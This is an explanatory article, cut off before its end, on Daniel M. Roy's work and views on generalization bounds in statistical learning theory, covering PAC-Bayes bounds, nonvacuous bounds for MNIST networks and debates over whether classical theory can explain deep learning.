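# Daniel M. Roy on what learning theory can and cannot say about modern AI

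## Who Daniel Roy is and what a generalization bound promises

Daniel M. Roy is a statistician and computer scientist at the University of Toronto. He works in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well trained models perform on data outside their training set, and why. He earned his degrees at MIT, finishing in 2011 with a doctorate on probabilistic programming (languages whose programs describe probability distributions), then held a research fellowship at Cambridge until he joined Toronto in 2014. He is a professor of statistics there and a founding faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Roy writes on his home page that he stepped down as Vector's research director on 31 December 2025 to join Google DeepMind in London as a visiting researcher, and that he is on leave from the university.

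Roy's views are scattered over talk abstracts and recordings, posts on X (where he writes as @roydanroy) and several dozen papers. The posts and abstracts are his own statements, but nearly all the papers have co-authors and so express shared views. His co-author on the neural network papers is often the machine learning researcher Gintare Karolina Dziugaite. In the abstract of his 2019 keynote at a machine learning workshop, *Progress on Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, Roy called generalization bounds "one of the main tools available for explaining the performance of learning algorithms". He then asked whether most published bounds are too loose to explain anything.

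### Risk and empirical risk

Take a program that labels photographs as cat or dog. Its risk is its average error on new data from the same source as its training data. If each wrong label counts as 1 and each right one as 0, the risk is the probability of a mistake on the next photograph. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because we have only a finite sample from the source. We can compute the empirical risk, which is the average error on the training data. Alquier (2021) explains in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that training reduces the empirical risk in the hope that the risk is not so different. A predictor generalizes when it has low error on new data, not only on the training data.

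The hope fails badly for a lookup table that stores every training photograph with its label and answers "cat" to everything else. Its empirical risk is zero, but it has no skill at classifying new photographs. Modern neural networks can behave like that table. Many are overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and experimenters have trained such networks to reproduce randomly assigned labels. Yet the same networks usually do well on new data when trained on the true labels, and most of Roy's work on deep learning is about why.

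Any theorem that connects the two kinds of risk needs an assumption about how new data relate to old. The usual one is the i.i.d. assumption, that all data points come independently from one unchanging distribution. Near-duplicate photographs from the same camera burst are not independent, and a model trained on summer photographs but used in winter gets data from a different distribution. In either case the standard theorems no longer apply. Part of Roy's later work tries to do without the assumption. His home page lists *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption* (2023), written with Blair Bilodeau and Jeffrey Negrea, and he recommends a talk at ETH Zurich on "removing assumptions from statistics". His bounds for neural networks, though, do assume i.i.d. data.

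### From one predictor to a whole class

A generalization bound is a theorem that, with a stated probability, puts an upper limit on the risk. The simplest case is a single predictor that someone picked before looking at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, then gives

risk ≤ empirical risk + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of examples, ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the probability of failure one is willing to accept. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 0.005, or half a percentage point. A fresh test set gives this kind of guarantee for a finished network.

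The confidence level, 1 − δ, is a probability over the draw of the data. Suppose a thousand teams each collected their own sample from the same source and computed the bound at δ = 0.05. On average, at most fifty of them would get a number below the true risk, and they could not tell this from their results. The 95% is not the probability that one particular network is good, since that network's risk is a fixed, unknown number. Higher confidence widens the margin only slightly because δ sits inside a logarithm. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the margin from 0.005 to about 0.008.

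This simple guarantee does not hold for a trained predictor, because the algorithm picks it for doing well on these same examples, and among enough candidates some will do well by luck. The classical solution, uniform convergence, bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk for every predictor in a class at once, so the guarantee covers whichever one training picks. For a class of M predictors, the M chances of failure add up in the worst case, and the margin becomes √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ). Alquier works through a case where the bound is informative. The best of 100 classifiers has an empirical risk of 0.26 on 1,000 examples, so its risk is below 0.322 at 95% confidence.

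Alquier's second case is a small neural network with 100 hidden units that reads images of 100 by 100 pixels. Each of its 1,000,100 weights is either +1 or −1, so there are 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible networks. Even if one of them classifies all 10,000 training images perfectly, the upper bound on its risk is far above 1. (Alquier prints 13.58; the formula with these inputs gives about 5.9.) A bound on an error rate is vacuous if its value is 1 or more, since no error rate exceeds 1; otherwise it is nonvacuous. A vacuous bound is still a true theorem, but it rules out no error rate, so it is not evidence that the network is bad.

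The trouble comes from the logarithm of the number of networks, which grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the margin depends on the ratio of weights to examples. Real-valued weights allow infinitely many networks, so theorists replace the count with a measure such as the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If a class can fit any labels on a sample of that size, a perfect fit to the true labels is no evidence that the network will do well on new data. For neural networks the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, therefore give the rule of thumb that uniform bounds of this kind need about as many training examples as parameters before they drop below 1. Their example is MNIST, a standard collection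 of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. A first layer of only 72 hidden units is enough to make the bound vacuous, because each unit has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, for a total of over 56,000 weights, close to the number of images.

Overparameterized networks violate that rule by definition. Uniform convergence can use finer measures than a parameter count, such as the size of the weights, so the rule does not invalidate the whole method. But a meaningful bound for a large network has to be based on something other than its parameter count.

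### The PAC-Bayes bound

The tool that Dziugaite and Roy chose goes back to work by John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester in the late 1990s. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the 1 − δ and "approximately" to the margin. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomized predictor: instead of one fixed setting of the weights there is a probability distribution over settings, and the program draws a new setting from it for each prediction. The bound depends on how far that distribution has moved from one fixed in advance. Germain and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, give it in a simple square-root form. With a constant due to Andreas Maurer, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once:

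R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

- P is the prior, the distribution over predictors fixed before training.
- Q is the posterior, the distribution chosen after it.
- R(Q) is the average risk of a predictor drawn from Q, and r(Q) is its average empirical risk.
- KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. It is zero when they are the same and infinite when Q allows something that P ruled out entirely.
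- n is the number of training examples and δ the accepted probability of failure, as before.

The names come from Bayesian statistics, where a prior expresses what someone believes. In this basic version of the theorem, P can be any distribution that doesn't depend on the training data, whether or not it reflects anyone's beliefs. A poor choice makes the KL large and the bound weak, but the theorem still holds.

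The proof shows why. For a fixed predictor, kl measures the mismatch between its empirical risk and its risk, as the KL divergence between two coins biased by those error rates. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, showed that e^(n·kl), averaged over all possible training sets, is at most 2√n. Because P was chosen before the data were seen, we can also average over the predictors in P and swap the order of the two averages, and the limit of 2√n still holds. By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity rarely exceeds its mean by a large factor), the average over P is then at most 2√n/δ on all but a fraction δ of training sets. The last step passes from P to Q using a general inequality, which adds a term of exactly KL(Q‖P). If P had depended on the data, we could not have swapped the averages, and the proof would have failed at that step.

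If P spreads its probability evenly over M predictors and Q puts all of its probability on one of them, the KL is ln M, the same quantity as in the uniform convergence bound for a finite class. If P instead gives that predictor probability one half, the KL is only ln 2, about 0.7, however many other predictors there are. So the PAC-Bayes bound depends on where in the class training ended up, rather than on the size of the class.

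For neural networks both distributions are usually bell curves around some setting of the weights, and the KL has two parts. One grows with the squared distance between the two centres, in units of the prior's width. The other grows as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior, and every weight adds to it. Suppose a network has a million weights and the two centres coincide. If the posterior is nine tenths as wide as the prior, the KL is about 10,000, but if it is one tenth as wide, the KL is about 1.8 million. With 60,000 examples, the first adds a margin of 0.29 and the second a margin of almost 4. Both cases have the same number of weights, and they differ in how precisely one must set those weights for the network to work.

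### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except for the sample size, which matches MNIST. Suppose n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and the randomized network has an empirical risk of 0.02. The logarithmic term ln(2√n/δ) is then 9.2.

With a KL of 5,000, the fraction under the root is 5,009.2 / 120,000, or 0.042. Its square root is 0.204, and adding the empirical risk gives a bound of about 0.22. With 95% confidence, the network errs on at most 22% of new images, and it may well err on far fewer. With a KL of 200,000, the same steps give about 1.31, which is vacuous. The bound becomes vacuous at a KL of about 115,000, a little under two units for each training example. At this scale, the logarithmic term and δ hardly affect the bound.

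The square-root form is also not the tightest available. The proof yields a limit on kl, and Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, describe how to bound the risk directly from that limit by finding the largest error rate whose kl from the empirical risk stays within it. This has no simple formula, but a computer can find the answer quickly. The square-root form replaces kl with a simpler, smaller quantity, which loosens the bound most when the empirical risk is near zero, as it usually is for large networks.

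| KL (invented) | Square-root form | Direct form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 50,000 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 200,000 | 1.31 | 0.97 |

The direct form lowers the bound from 0.22 to 0.13 with no new data or assumptions. It can never exceed 1, because it is restricted to possible error rates, so even the KL of 200,000 in the last row gives 0.97, which counts as nonvacuous. A nonvacuous bound can therefore still be weak. On a problem with two equally common labels, a coin flip has a risk of 0.5, so a bound of 0.61 doesn't rule out that the network does worse than the coin.

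## Roy's standard: a bound must be tight enough to explain

Roy stated this standard in *Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 abstract for a workshop on PAC-Bayes methods: "Logically, in order to explain generalization, we need nonvacuous bounds." The sentence also appears in his paper with Dziugaite from that year, and Roy (2017) used it again for a seminar at McGill University in November. In *Understanding generalization in deep learning*, for a talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto, he used a narrower wording, about explaining generalization "in terms of bounds". The narrower claim is easier to defend because it specifies what kind of bounds theorists need if they already use them, but leaves open whether generalization could be explained without bounds.

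In his 2019 keynote, Roy questioned whether most bounds have "any explanatory power in the nonasymptotic regime of actual machine learning practice". "Nonasymptotic" refers to the amounts of data people really have. A bound that provably shrinks to zero as the data grow without limit may still be above 1 at 55,000 examples. For his MIT talk *Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks via PAC-Bayes*, Roy promised to review where other researchers had and had not made progress by "our strict criteria".

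Put together from these abstracts and the 2017 paper, the argument runs as follows.

1. A proposed explanation points to some property of the network, the training algorithm or the data, for example that training favours small weights.
2. The property explains the network's low risk only if one can derive a low risk from it, at the network and data sizes where people observe the success.
3. In statistical learning theory that derivation is a generalization bound, and a vacuous bound is compatible with every error rate.

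Conclusion: an explanation that rests on a vacuous bound is incomplete.

Few theorists dispute the part about vacuous bounds. *Tight Generalization Bounds* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 study by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, who found almost all existing bounds vacuous on current tasks and concluded that the proof of such a bound is no evidence of a causal link. The demand for a derivation is more disputable. Epidemiologists established from data, without a theorem, that smoking causes lung cancer, and one could try to explain generalization the same way.

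A bound can be tight without explaining anything. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020), which Roy co-wrote, points out that a held-out test set gives a sharp estimate of the risk but is "essentially silent" as a theory, because the estimate depends on every detail of the finished network.

### Computing a bound for a trained network

As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew in 2017, nobody had yet computed a nonvacuous bound for a trained neural network with more parameters than training examples. The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. Dziugaite and Roy based their attempt on a guess that SGD finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearby weight settings works almost as well, a region researchers call a flat minimum. Writing down the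 weights takes fewer digits in a flat minimum than in a sharp one. A flat minimum also permits a wide posterior, which keeps the KL small.

John Langford and Rich Caruana had used this idea in 2001 on networks with two hidden units. They moved each weight in turn to see how far it could go before the training error rose noticeably. That fails for large networks, where changing a single weight often has no visible effect on the training error, so testing weights one at a time doesn't show which ones matter. Dziugaite and Roy used an optimizer to find all the widths together.

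They first trained ordinary networks on 55,000 images from MNIST and tested them on another 10,000. They merged the ten digits into two classes (0 to 4 and 5 to 9) because the standard PAC-Bayes bounds cover two-class problems. The networks had one to three hidden layers, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, and SGD passed through the training data 20 times.

They then turned each network into a distribution over weights. The posterior gives each weight its own bell curve, initially centred on the trained value. The prior also consists of bell curves, but these all have the same width and are centred on the random values the weights had before training. Centring the prior on zero instead gave much worse bounds. Dziugaite and Roy explain the difference by symmetry. If two hidden units are swapped along with their connections, the list of weights changes but the network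 computes the same function. A KL calculated on weights still counts this change as distance, even though it makes no difference to the predictions. The random starting values already favour one arrangement of the units, and if training mostly keeps that arrangement, the trained weights stay close to the starting values. The theorem allows this prior because the starting values do not depend on the data.

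The width of the prior has no natural value, so they optimized it too, over a grid fixed in advance. They divided δ among the candidate widths to keep the bound valid for whichever one was selected. This adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound.

Next, they minimized the bound itself, in its square-root form. A count of mistakes has no slope for an optimizer to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth loss that is never smaller than the count. At each of 200,000 steps the program added random noise to the weights, then adjusted the centres and widths of the posterior and the width of the prior. Wider bell curves lower the KL but make the randomized network less accurate on the training data, so the optimization balances the KL against training error.

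Finally, they evaluated the result with the tighter, direct form of the bound. Computing the randomized network's exact empirical risk would require averaging over infinitely many weight settings, so they drew 150,000 settings and added a small allowance for sampling error. Each bound in the table holds with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Training error | Test error | Training error, randomized | Test error, randomized | KL | Bound |
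|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
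| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.7% | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

All six bounds for true labels are well below 50%, so they show that the randomized networks do better than guessing. The best available upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 million to 187 million, which is at least hundreds of times the number of images.

The last row is the control. Dziugaite and Roy trained the smallest one-layer design on coin-flip labels until it reproduced nearly all of them, which took 120 passes through the data. The top row uses the same design, so a bound based on the number of weights would not distinguish the two. But the KL is 39 times larger in the control, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing about new images. The 135.2% is the square-root margin alone; the direct form would give about 99%, which is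 no more useful. The optimization also did poorly on this network. It would have done best to return to the prior, which doesn't fit the random labels but has an error near 50% and a KL near zero.

The bounds are loose, at roughly five to six times the measured test error of the randomized networks. Dziugaite and Roy claimed only to "demonstrate nontrivial generalization", not to account for its full extent. The bounds also rise as the test error falls. From one to two to three layers of 600 units, the test error goes from 1.8% to 1.6% to 1.3%, while the bound goes from 16.1% to 18.6% to 20.1%. Dziugaite and Roy stress how little the bounds grow for networks several times larger, and they suspect that the uncounted symmetries inflate the KL more in big networks. But choosing the network with the lowest bound would have meant picking one of the two with the highest test error.

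One way to tighten these bounds is to move the prior closer to where training ends up. In his McGill abstract, Roy discussed Entropy-SGD, a training algorithm that seeks flat regions. He and Dziugaite had found that it indirectly optimizes a PAC-Bayes bound, but does so by adjusting the prior to the data, which the theorem forbids. They addressed this problem with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the outcome, and obtained tighter bounds, though these relied on some approximations. The 2017 experiments covered one small dataset and one type of network. Other researchers have since computed bounds for much larger systems. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives bounds for language models.

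### What the 2017 bound certifies

The 16.1% bound applies to the randomized network, not the one SGD produced. The theorem bounds the average error over the posterior, which can be low even when a particular setting of the weights performs badly.

The original network isn't at the centre of the posterior, because the optimization could move the centre. Dziugaite and Roy checked how far the centre had moved by drawing 10,000 settings from the posterior. For every network trained on true labels, the original was closer to the centre than all 10,000, measured in units of the posterior's widths. This makes it plausible that the original belongs to the same good region, and its test error is lower than that of the randomized version. A proof would need more, and they wrote that going back to an ordinary network "may require additional structure".

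Other papers have the same problem. Locus Lab (2019), a machine learning group at Carnegie Mellon University, described a trade-off across the literature: the numerically small bounds apply only to a modified network, such as a randomized or compressed one, and the bounds for the original network are large. By Roy's own standard, then, the 2017 result explains the success of a network closely related to the one people use.

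It also leaves open why SGD ends up in a wide region. Dziugaite and Roy say that explaining this is the hard work that remains, and they suggest that one condition may be data on which a near-perfect classifier exists. In Princeton's 2018 lecture slides, *Theoretically understanding deep learning*, the speaker objected that the 2017 bounds don't provide a "complexity measure", a quantity one could calculate for any network and reason about. The objection has some force, since the bound is found by a numerical search over hundreds of thousands of separate widths. The speaker also conceded that quantitative bounds are too weak to explain generalization in networks with 20 million parameters.

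### Where norm-based bounds fail

The best-known candidates for such a quantity are norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. Peter Bartlett showed in the late 1990s that a network with small weights can have a good bound however many weights it has. Theorists later proposed that SGD keeps the weights small even when the training objective doesn't penalize large ones. Dziugaite and Roy write that the field widely accepted norm-based bounds as at least a "qualitative" explanation, so they calculated one.

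They picked a bound by Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro based on the path norm. To compute this norm, one takes every route from an input to the output, multiplies the absolute values of the weights along it, and adds up the products. For a network with d layers, D inputs and m training examples, the term that the bound adds to the training loss is, apart from a small allowance for confidence,

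2L · 2^d · φ · √( ln(2D) / m ) · (largest input value)

where φ is the path norm and 1/L is the margin, the amount by which the output must clear the decision threshold before an example counts as fully correct. With two layers, 784 pixels between 0 and 1, and 55,000 images, this comes to about 0.09 × L × φ. The bound is therefore vacuous as soon as the path norm exceeds about eleven times the margin.

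The usual random starting weights already exceed that limit. To help the bound, Dziugaite and Roy cut the spread of the starting weights by a factor of 400 and chose L after the fact to minimize the bound. It still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had dropped appreciably below chance. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. When they added a penalty on the path norm, the bound stayed below 1 only at strengths that ruined the network's performance, with training errors of about 20% and 30%. Even then, the bound was no better than the 50% error rate of guessing. They note that this does not rule out a better bound from similar assumptions. It does show that the accepted explanation lacked the step from small norms to low risk.

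### Testing whether loose bounds get the trends right

Defenders of loose bounds reply that the constants in most bounds are not the best possible, and that the purpose of a bound is to identify qualitative patterns or suggest new algorithms. Dziugaite and colleagues call this the standard retort. Bounds of 400% for one network and 600% for another guarantee nothing, but they may still correctly predict that the second network will do worse. The Princeton slides include a check of this kind, showing that one ingredient of the speaker's bound, a measure of how well each layer damps noise, is much better after training on normal data than on corrupted data.

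Roy and his co-authors answer that many bounds get the trends wrong too. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had shown in 2019 that some leading bounds grow as the training set grows, while the actual error shrinks. A more basic difficulty is that the theorem no longer supports the explanation once the defender stops relying on the bound's numerical value. The explanation then rests on an empirical claim, that a certain quantity rises and falls with the risk, which needs an empirical test.

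Jiang and colleagues had run a large test of that sort, and the 2020 study refined it. Dziugaite and colleagues trained image networks on two collections, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (digits from Street View photographs). They varied the depth, the width, the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the number of training images, from 6,250 to 50,000. Counting the choice of collection, there were 1,000 combinations. They trained ten networks for each, 10,000 in all, and excluded 300 that did not fit their training data closely enough. For each remaining network they calculated 24 measures, many taken from published bounds with the constants left out.

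They then compared settings that differ in only one respect, such as four blocks of layers against five. A measure's sign-error is the share of network pairs for which it wrongly predicts which network has the higher test error. A perfect measure scores 0, a coin flip 0.5, and a measure that is wrong every time scores 1. They left out pairs whose difference in test error could be noise.

Jiang and colleagues had averaged their scores over all settings, which can hide a failure. Suppose a measure is right in 90 comparisons and wrong in the other 10, where only the depth changes. Its average sign-error is only 0.1, yet it gets the effect of depth backwards. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore scored each measure by its worst comparison, arguing that a theory "cannot simply predict well on average".

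They illustrate the danger of correlations with the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Its risk has a provable bound proportional to the norm of its weights. But multiplying all the weights by ten changes none of its answers, so the risk stays the same while the bound grows tenfold. The norm reflects how the data and the training method interacted but does not cause the low risk, and the correlation breaks when someone changes the norm directly.

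On the worst-case score, all 24 measures failed. For each there was at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time. The results differ by what changed between the two settings:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell with more data. Some norm-based ones rose, mostly in shallow, narrow networks, in line with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. A few based on PAC-Bayes bounds did better in some of them.
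- **Width.** Every measure had a worst-case score close to 1, but width hardly affected the error of these overparameterized networks. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The worst-case score is harsh because one odd comparison can give a measure a score of 1, and adding settings can only make a measure look worse. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory has a limited scope and use the failures to find those limits. One flatness measure from a PAC-Bayes bound did well when depth increased from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five, with almost all its failures on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in about nine tenths of the comparisons.

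A version of the path norm was among the better measures, with a good average score and strong results on SVHN. A quantity can therefore be informative about generalization even when the bound built on it is vacuous, as the path-norm bound was on MNIST. This is a point in favour of the standard retort, but the evidence comes from thousands of trained networks, not from the proof of the bound.

### A later shift towards the data

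Roy's more recent work with Dziugaite focuses less on the bound for a single network and more on the data. *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2025) measures a dataset's complexity by the size of the smallest network that reaches a given error on it. In slides for a seminar on that work, Dziugaite and Roy state that generalization in deep learning depends on the data and that "we have no good way (yet) of modelling real data". They describe nonvacuous bounds for MNIST, their achievement in 2017, as a "bonus".

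Their argument links the size of that smallest network to scaling laws, the regular patterns in how error falls as data and models grow. In the simplest version, if the necessary size grows no faster than 1/ε^p as the target error ε shrinks, the risk falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(p+1)), where n is the number of examples. For p = 1, four times the data halves the bound. If the risk falls more slowly than that in experiments, the data must be more complex than p = 1 allows.

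This reasoning uses only the rate and leaves the constants unspecified, so Roy now relies on trends himself. The rate describes what happens as n grows without limit, but experiments stop at a finite n. He and Dziugaite therefore present the measured scaling laws as evidence about complexity rather than proof.

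## Whether learning theory can explain deep learning: Roy and his rivals

Roy's standard assumes that learning theory has tools that can meet it. Some critics say the classical tools have failed on neural networks. Others think existing theory is already enough, and a third group expects a different kind of theory, modelled on physics. Roy has co-written both a defence of one classical tool and proofs that newer tools fail on problems much simpler than neural networks. His position among these views is inferred from that joint work.

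### The case that the classical tools failed

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly drawn labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly using the usual training methods and little extra time. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, a network fitted about 95% of the random labels.

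A network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 0.9, since it can only guess among ten classes. Any valid bound on the gap between them must be at least 0.9. If the bound depends only on the architecture and the training algorithm, it is the same for a network trained on the true labels, where a bound of 0.9 explains almost nothing.

This argument doesn't affect bounds that depend on the particular trained network. Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bound, for instance, was vacuous for random labels and nonvacuous for true ones. Theorists proposed many such bounds, mostly based on the norms of the trained weights.

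In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter set five conditions for a bound on generalization error. The bound should be small, vary with the network's width and depth as the error does, and apply to the unmodified network that SGD produced. It should also grow as more training labels are corrupted, and shrink with more data as fast as the error does. They knew of no bound that met all five conditions.

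In their main experiment, they trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, but two leading bounds grew as m^0.68. Quadrupling the data cut the error by about 45% and multiplied the bounds by about 2.6. With more data, the weights ended up further from their starting values, and the bounds increase with that distance. This growth was less of a problem when each training step used more examples.

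Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence fails to give a useful bound in some examples, even if we shrink the class as far as possible, to only the predictors that training produces. These predictors all have risk below some small ε, but the best two-sided bound (one that limits the gap between risk and training error in both directions) is still at least about 1 − ε.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a signal and a very large number that are pure noise. Training leaves the signal in the weights, along with the summed noise of all the training examples. On a new input, the signal determines the answer because the new noise is unrelated to the stored noise. But reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set makes the stored noise outweigh the signal, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed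 set is exactly as probable as the original, so a uniform bound can't exclude all such sets as improbable. It has to cover a classifier with a risk near 0 and an empirical risk of 1 on the reversed set.

A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two nested spheres, behaved the same way. More data lowered its test error, but when they moved the training points to the other sphere, it still misclassified every one. They concluded that training produces boundaries that are simple overall but have "microscopic complexities" near the training points.

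Together, the two papers show that a bound has to depend on the trained network and that two-sided uniform convergence may fail even then, which leaves few of the standard tools. Some AI safety researchers writing in 2026 call the papers fatal to the attempt to explain deep learning with generalization bounds. That goes further than the theorem, which concerns constructed examples. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights, but they also extend the negative result to PAC-Bayes bounds in their settings.

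### Bounding a stand-in for the trained predictor

Roy's joint reply came the same year. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor h in such examples. They apply it to a surrogate Q instead, a predictor close to h that depends less on the details of the training data. On average over training sets,

risk(h) − empirical risk(h) = [risk(h) − risk(Q)] + [risk(Q) − empirical risk(Q)] + [empirical risk(Q) − empirical risk(h)]

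Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle bracket, over the class of possible surrogates. The other two brackets measure how much h and Q differ and need separate arguments.

One of their examples is a simple version of the flipped-data trick. The inputs are strings of, say, 100 bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. The learned predictor is right on every string except the opposites of its training inputs, made by swapping every 0 and 1. With 1,000 training examples, it is wrong on at most 1,000 of the 2^100 possible strings. But the predictor learned from the opposite training set would almost certainly get every real training example wrong, so uniform convergence fails.

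To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues discard the first k bits of every training input and average over all their possible values. This leaves the average risk unchanged and barely raises the training error. The chance of an error on any particular opposite falls from 1 to roughly 2^(−k), which is enough for uniform convergence to hold. By their formula, discarding 20 of the 100 bits gives a bound of 1.4% on the gap, and discarding 30 gives about 0.001%.

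The other example is linear regression with more features than examples, where the predictor fits noisy labels exactly. Here the surrogate is the predictor that the same inputs would have produced without label noise. Using this surrogate yields essentially the same risk bound that Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2019. Negrea and colleagues first claimed a result under slightly weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error and they adopted Bartlett's conditions.

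The defence succeeds only in part. In the regression example, the brackets that uniform convergence doesn't handle never vanish, because they include the noise that h has fitted. The method also needs a good surrogate. If Q ignores the data completely, the middle bracket is zero and the other two add up to the original gap, so the method explains nothing. Negrea and colleagues found good surrogates for two problems whose structure they knew, neither of which involves a neural network. They showed that the method can be useful even when uniform convergence fails for h, but they did not use it to explain deep learning.

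### The case that existing theory is enough

In *Position: Deep Learning Is Not so Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) rejects the premise that learning theory cannot explain neural networks. The supposed anomalies include benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well, and double descent, where the error rises and then falls again as models grow. Wilson argues that other kinds of model show them too, and that long-standing PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds can characterize them rigorously. The unifying idea is a soft inductive bias, which means allowing a very flexible class of predictors but preferring the simpler ones among those that fit the data.

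The countable-hypothesis bound shows how a preference can replace a restriction. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each predictor h a probability P(h). The margin for h is then

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The class can be infinite because the bound depends on the probability P(h) of the chosen predictor, not on the number of predictors in the class. Suppose P(h) is 2^(−b) for a predictor whose shortest description takes b bits. If a network with millions of weights compresses to 10,000 bits and makes no errors on 60,000 training examples with two possible labels, then with δ = 0.05 the bound on its risk is about 0.24. If the labels are coin flips, a network from the same class that reproduces them all needs about 60,000 bits, and the bound rises to 0.59, which is worse than guessing.

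The figures in that example are invented, and the good result depends on the assumption that the network compresses well. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) examined this dependence for PAC-Bayes bounds in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* They proved that, for most such bounds in the literature, the best achievable value depends only on how the training error is distributed among predictors drawn from the prior. Two problems that share that distribution get the same guarantee, however much their networks or data otherwise differ.

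A tight guarantee therefore requires a prior that already favours good predictors. To certify an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples with a standard bound by Olivier Catoni, the prior must give a probability of at least 5 in a trillion to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. Even a prior built on 20 perfect clusters of the MNIST digits, with only the label of each cluster left to guess, gives such predictors a probability of about 2 in 10^20, which is more than 100 million times too small.

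In practice, researchers often meet the requirement by training the prior on part of the data. The remaining data could then serve as an ordinary test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes bounds with plain test-set bounds in fourteen published cases, and the test-set bound was tighter in thirteen. They conclude that PAC-Bayes "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight".

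The comparison is less informative about priors fixed before training, such as the one in the 2017 paper. In a 2022 paper, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight bounds with a data-independent prior that favours compressible networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit that success to the idea of compression rather than to the PAC-Bayes theorem. This supports Wilson's emphasis on simplicity, but it does not explain why training on real data finds networks that compress so well.

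### How much a trained model must reveal

Another family of bounds depends on how much information a trained model carries about its training data. The intuition is that a model can't have overfitted examples it carries little information about. Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou made this precise in 2020 with conditional mutual information (CMI). Their definition starts by drawing n pairs of examples and flipping a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. CMI measures how much someone who sees all the pairs can learn about the coin flips from the trained model. It is zero if the model doesn't depend on its data, and it grows with n if most of the flips can be worked out from the model.

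Roy and his co-authors tested these bounds in stochastic convex optimization, a simplified setting where the loss is shaped like a bowl, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The constant L limits how steep the loss can be, and R limits the size of the allowed parameters. Theorists already knew that suitably tuned gradient descent does well here, with a gap of order LR/√n however many parameters there are. They had proved this using stability, a measure of how little replacing one training example changes the output.

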